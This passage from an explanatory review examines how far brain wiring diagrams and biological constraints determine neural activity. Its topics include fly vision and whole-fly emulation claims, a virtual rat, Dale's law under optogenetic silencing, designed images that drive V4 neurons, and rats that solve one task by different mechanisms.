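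Even with all these constraints, the 50 versions differed in how some cells behaved. Real T4c cells prefer upward motion, but the simulated ones preferred upward motion in some versions, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The downward group's error was only about 0.4% higher than the upward group's, so task performance barely distinguished the right mechanism from a wrong one. The upward and downward groups differed in which of two inhibitory inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, responded to light and which to dark. An experimenter who recorded only T4c could discard the versions with the wrong motion preference, and the remaining ones would also be right about Mi4 and Mi9.

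The approach would have failed if training had improved the predictions of direction no more than random numbers did. It could still fail on untested predictions. One is that T4c responds most strongly to a dark disc followed by a bright edge moving upwards. If the real cell responded more strongly to a plain bright edge, the model would be wrong about how the light and dark pathways interact.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) objects that the learned numbers depend on the task the researchers assumed and might have to change for a different one. This is a fair concern, since motion detection is only one function of the fly's visual system. The paper proposes inferring the numbers from molecular measurements of the synapses instead, but the data needed to check such inferences don't exist yet.

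### Why wiring leaves activity undetermined

A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose it excites itself through a connection of known strength 0.5, but nobody has measured its gain g, which is how strongly it responds to its input:

x(t+1) = 0.5 g x(t)

The effect of a brief input halves at every step if g is 1, but lasts indefinitely if g is 2. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, but recording the neuron for two steps would distinguish them.

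In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in large networks. A "teacher" network stood in for the brain. A "student" network received the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, and learned to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons. The researchers then checked the student's predictions for the remaining neurons against the teacher's known activity. Two of the teachers had wiring from real animals, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the other from the circuit that tracks heading in adult flies.

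The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity. But recording a small number of neurons allowed the student network to predict the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. Recording a neuron helps predict the others because its activity depends on inputs that arrive through known connections. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons. The same number might therefore be enough for a much larger brain, provided the dimensionality of its activity is no higher.

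Student networks that weren't given the teacher's wiring failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons, which fits the warnings of Qian and colleagues about partial recordings. But the teacher and student were built from the same kind of equations, and modellers can't be sure that their equations are the right kind for a real brain.

The fly model succeeded without recordings, but Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that cells of the same type behave identically, which removed most of the freedom that the students had. Connections in the optic lobe are also sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the importance of sparseness with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, trained the copy on the same task, and compared individual units in the two networks. The median correlation was 0.85 when only 10% of the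 possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When they also gave the copy rough estimates of the strengths, the median correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the connections were.

Mammalian cortex has no complete connectome, so modellers have to combine partial sources. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) found that anatomical structure influenced but did not determine the activity of recurrent networks, and that data on how neurons respond were the decisive constraint. Its analysis left out inhibitory cells. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) combined wiring, measurements of synapses and cell types, and recordings in a model of about 67,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex. They trained it only on responses to drifting stripes, but it generalised to new contrasts and natural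 scenes, so it had not merely memorised the responses to stripes.

### Whole-fly models: what was announced and what was shown

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a virtual body. According to Carboncopies, a brain-emulation organisation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress".

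The connectome covered the fly's brain but not its body, so the link between brain and muscles was missing. Eon's chief executive told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that the company couldn't trace the actual motor neurons. It instead connected brain activity associated with particular movements to an existing body model. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used reinforcement learning to train networks to join the pieces. Srinivas Turaga, the last-named author of the fly vision study, told the magazine that a random network connected to the body in this way might also walk, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to rule this out. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

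Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* (2026) that realistic walking proves little. They connected the 302-neuron connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They sent signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into forces on the fly's legs. The model walked very much like a fly.

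All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system, though their paper doesn't report that comparison. Realistic movement doesn't require a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies under the control of a network trained only to imitate real flies. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the fly brain's wiring as a controller. Before crediting the wiring, researchers need to show that scrambled wiring does worse.

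Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, made such comparisons with two connectomes of the brain and nerve cord, one from a female fly and one from a male. Each connectome defined a network of about 160,000 simple spiking neurons, with connection weights that came from synapse counts and were not trained. The controls shuffled the wiring to different degrees. The most drastic control reassigned connections across the whole nervous system. A milder one exchanged partners only within a cell type, and another kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts.

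| Behaviour | With the real wiring | With shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis (the feeding tube) towards sugar | Every run, in both flies | The motor neuron kept firing after swaps within cell types, but fell almost silent with shuffled counts |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | Both flies, more weakly in the female | Weaker in most tests, even after swaps within cell types |
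| Rhythmic activity in the leg circuits | Both flies, but only with continuous units | Lost with shuffled counts; partly kept after swaps within the same cell type and leg |
| Standing, or walking on six legs | Neither fly | Not applicable |

The results for feeding suggest that a model needs the right cell types and connection strengths but not the exact partner of every cell. The leg reflex seems to depend on finer detail. These comparisons often used only five shuffled networks of each kind. The real network would fall outside the range of five shuffled ones by chance a third of the time, so agreement between several tests matters more than any single test.

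The leg rhythm is evidence that more realistic units are not always better. With spiking neurons, at most 5% of 4,320 runs produced a rhythm, while simpler units with continuous activity produced one in both flies. Spikes may still matter in a fly, since the spiking model used generic neurons and its parameter values may have been wrong.

For walking and stable flight, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which signals from the connectome could start and steer. Such additions can be misleading. Another group had reported that a whole-fly model could navigate towards an odour and that rewired versions could not. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt the model, a hand-written rule handled the navigation, and the network supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was. Rewiring could disrupt that number and so stop the navigation, even though the wiring itself contained no method for finding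 an odour.

### A virtual rat compared with real recordings

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) also trained a network to imitate an animal's movements, but tested it on brain recordings not used in training. The network had no biological wiring, and its realism came from the simulated rat body it controlled and the real rats it imitated.

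The researchers think that parts of the brain compute inverse dynamics, which means working out the forces that will produce a desired movement. For a single object moving in a straight line, this is

force = mass × desired acceleration

so accelerating a 0.2-kilogram object at 3 metres per second squared takes 0.6 newtons. In a rat, the force needed at each joint also depends on the animal's posture, the movement of its other joints and its contact with the ground. The network received the movement that a real rat was about to make and learned by reinforcement learning to produce forces that reproduced it. Harvard (2024) reports that the virtual rat could also imitate behaviours it hadn't trained on.

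Aldarondo and colleagues then found that the network's activity predicted recordings from the motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region involved in movement, better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. If position, speed or posture had predicted the neural activity equally well, the recordings would have given no reason to think that these regions compute forces.

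A trained network gives an encoding model richer features than a list of joint angles does, which might explain some of the advantage. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, the network also fitted the recordings better than models that represented other things, which is the more convincing comparison. Another control would be to train the same network to make the same movements with a body of the wrong weight. If it predicted the neurons' activity just as well, the realistic body would not be contributing much. The recordings also can't show that the rat's brain uses its force-related activity to control movement. Showing that would require an intervention.

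### When Dale's law matters and when it doesn't

Some biological constraints make a network look more like a brain without changing what we can conclude from it. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to put large-scale brain wiring into networks that perform tasks. In one project, researchers gave recurrent networks the connection patterns of several species' brains and trained them on working memory. The patterns affected how the networks learned, but they did no better than randomly wired networks.

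Dale's law, which makes each cell either excitatory or inhibitory, often has a similarly small effect on performance. Balwani, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing biologically constrained RNNs with Dale's backprop and topologically-informed pruning*, note that it makes networks harder to train. Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*, avoided this problem with a design based on inhibitory cells in the brain, and their networks learned as well as ordinary ones. This helps modellers who want separate cell types, but equal performance is no evidence about whether Dale's law matters to the brain's mechanism.

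The law can make a large difference once an experimenter intervenes. Suppose that two brain areas, A and B, are both active on 75% of trials and both silent on the rest. There are at least two possible circuits:

- A receives an input on 75% of trials and always activates B, which sends nothing back.
- A and B each receive their own input on 50% of trials, independently, and each always activates the other. At least one input arrives on 1 − 0.5² = 75% of trials.

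Silencing B distinguishes the two circuits, which no amount of passive recording from these two areas could do. With B silenced, A is still active on 75% of trials in the one-way circuit but on only 50% in the two-way circuit, where it no longer receives input from B.

Neuroscientists can silence a brain area with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified cells. They often do this by activating the area's inhibitory cells. Researchers tested whether fitted networks can predict the effects. They trained the networks to reproduce the activity of simulated circuits in which two areas were connected in one direction or both. Ordinary recurrent networks reproduced undisturbed activity better than networks with biological constraints. But when the researchers stimulated or silenced an area, the ordinary networks' predictions of the change in response rate were off by an average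 of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained networks.

The constrained networks also did better with recordings from six areas of mouse cortex, predicting more accurately how silencing an area would change the animal's licking. In both tests, most of the improvement came from Dale's law and from a rule that inhibitory cells connect only within their own area. Making the units spike had little effect. These results make sense because the light acts on inhibitory cells. A network that lets those cells excite their targets, or inhibit distant areas directly, gets even the immediate effect of the light wrong. The constrained networks fitted the undisturbed recordings less well than the ordinary ones, so their better predictions of the interventions are the only reason to prefer them.

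### Images designed to drive chosen neurons

Experimenters can also intervene on what an animal sees. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, started with an encoding model that predicted responses in visual area V4 from the activity of a feedforward network. They then used the model to design images. Starting from a random image x, they repeatedly changed its pixels in the direction that raised the predicted response R of a chosen site:

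Δx = η ∂R/∂x

This is the same calculation as in training, except that it changes the image and leaves the weights alone.

The researchers showed the images to monkeys while recording from V4. At about two-thirds of the sites, the synthetic images produced more activity than any naturalistic image in the experiment, typically by around 40%. Activating one site while keeping its neighbours quiet was harder and worked only partly.

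This was a more demanding test than predicting responses to more photographs, because the designed images looked unlike anything used to fit the model. If they had produced no more activity than ordinary images, that would have suggested that the model relied on properties that merely accompany, in photographs, whatever drives the neurons. They did produce more, which shows that the model captured much of what excites these neurons. The result doesn't show that V4 computes its responses the way the network does, because the researchers changed only the input, not the circuit.

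### Inferring a small circuit and then perturbing it

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, looked for a simple circuit behind the activity of many neurons. They studied a task in which a cue indicates whether to judge the colour or the motion of a display and ignore the other. Their method describes the activity y of the whole population as a mixture of a few hidden quantities x, which influence one another through a small set of connections w:

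y = Qx

τ dx/dt = −x + f(wx + w_in u)

Here u is the task's input, w_in carries it into the small circuit, and Q maps the circuit's activity onto the neurons. Fitting both equations together produces a wiring diagram whose elements stand for things like "the colour cue" or "evidence about motion".

In recurrent networks trained on the task, the method found that the cue suppresses the irrelevant information. For example, the colour cue inhibits the response to motion. A diagram like this might only summarise the activity, so the researchers tested it by changing the trained networks. A change Δw to one connection of the small circuit corresponds to a pattern of small changes across the large network:

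ΔW = Q Δw Qᵀ

The researchers made these changes, and the networks' choices shifted as the small circuit predicted. If the networks had made the same choices as before, or errors the circuit didn't predict, the inferred circuit would not have been the mechanism behind their choices, however well it fitted their activity.

Langdon and Engel found similar suppression in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing the same task. They didn't perturb the monkeys' brains, so the causal evidence applies only to the artificial networks. To do the corresponding experiment in an animal, researchers would have to change particular patterns of connections, or at least of activity, across many neurons at once.

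### Rats that solve one task in different ways

A task may not have a single mechanism for a model to capture. Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats on a task much like the one Langdon and Engel studied. The rats heard a series of sound pulses, each on the left or right and high or low in pitch. A cue indicated whether they should judge which side or which pitch was more common.

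The researchers assumed that a rat adds up the evidence along one direction of its neural activity. A pulse moves the activity by an amount i, and the circuit's dynamics then convert this into a lasting change in the running total. The selection vector s describes that conversion, so the pulse's eventual effect on the decision is s · i. If the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the contexts in which the pulse is relevant and irrelevant, the difference in its effect is

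s₁ · i₁ − s₂ · i₂ = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where a bar means the average over the two contexts and Δ the difference between them. The context can therefore change the input (Δi), the way the circuit selects evidence from it (Δs), or both. A change in the input can also act directly, by moving the running total at once, or indirectly, through activity that the circuit converts later.

Let the first coordinate of the activity be the running total.

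| Mechanism | Relevant context | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change of input | i = (1, 0), s = (1, 0) | i = (0, 0), s = (1, 0) |
| Indirect change of input | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 1) | i = (0, 0), s = (1, 1) |
| Change of selection | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 1) | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 0) |

In every row, a pulse eventually adds 1 to the total when it is relevant and 0 when it isn't, so all three animals could do the task equally well. They would differ in how soon the context affects a pulse's influence. With a direct change, the effect is immediate. In the other cases, the circuit needs time to convert the pulse, so the context makes less difference to pulses that arrive just before the rat has to choose.

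The rats all performed well, but they differed in this timing, and the differences in their behaviour correlated with differences in how neurons in the frontal cortex responded to pulses. The evidence for separate mechanisms depends on both the variation in timing and this correlation, so it doesn't establish cause. It also distinguishes a direct change of input from the alternatives better than it distinguishes an indirect change from a change of selection, because those two can look alike in both timing and behaviour.

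A network that matches the average of several rats may therefore match none of them. If half the rats used a direct change and half a change of selection, the averaged data would suggest a mixture that no rat used. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a model to each animal and checking whether it predicts that animal's later behaviour better than a model fitted to another animal does. Comparing the two fly connectomes requires the same care, and their data are also uneven. A looming disc triggered the take-off signal in the male's network but never in the female's. Muñoz Arias traced some of the differences between the flies to specific connections. But many cells in the female's left eye and optic lobe have no identified type, and her network failed to steer in one direction by sight because of a gap in the data, not a difference between the animals.
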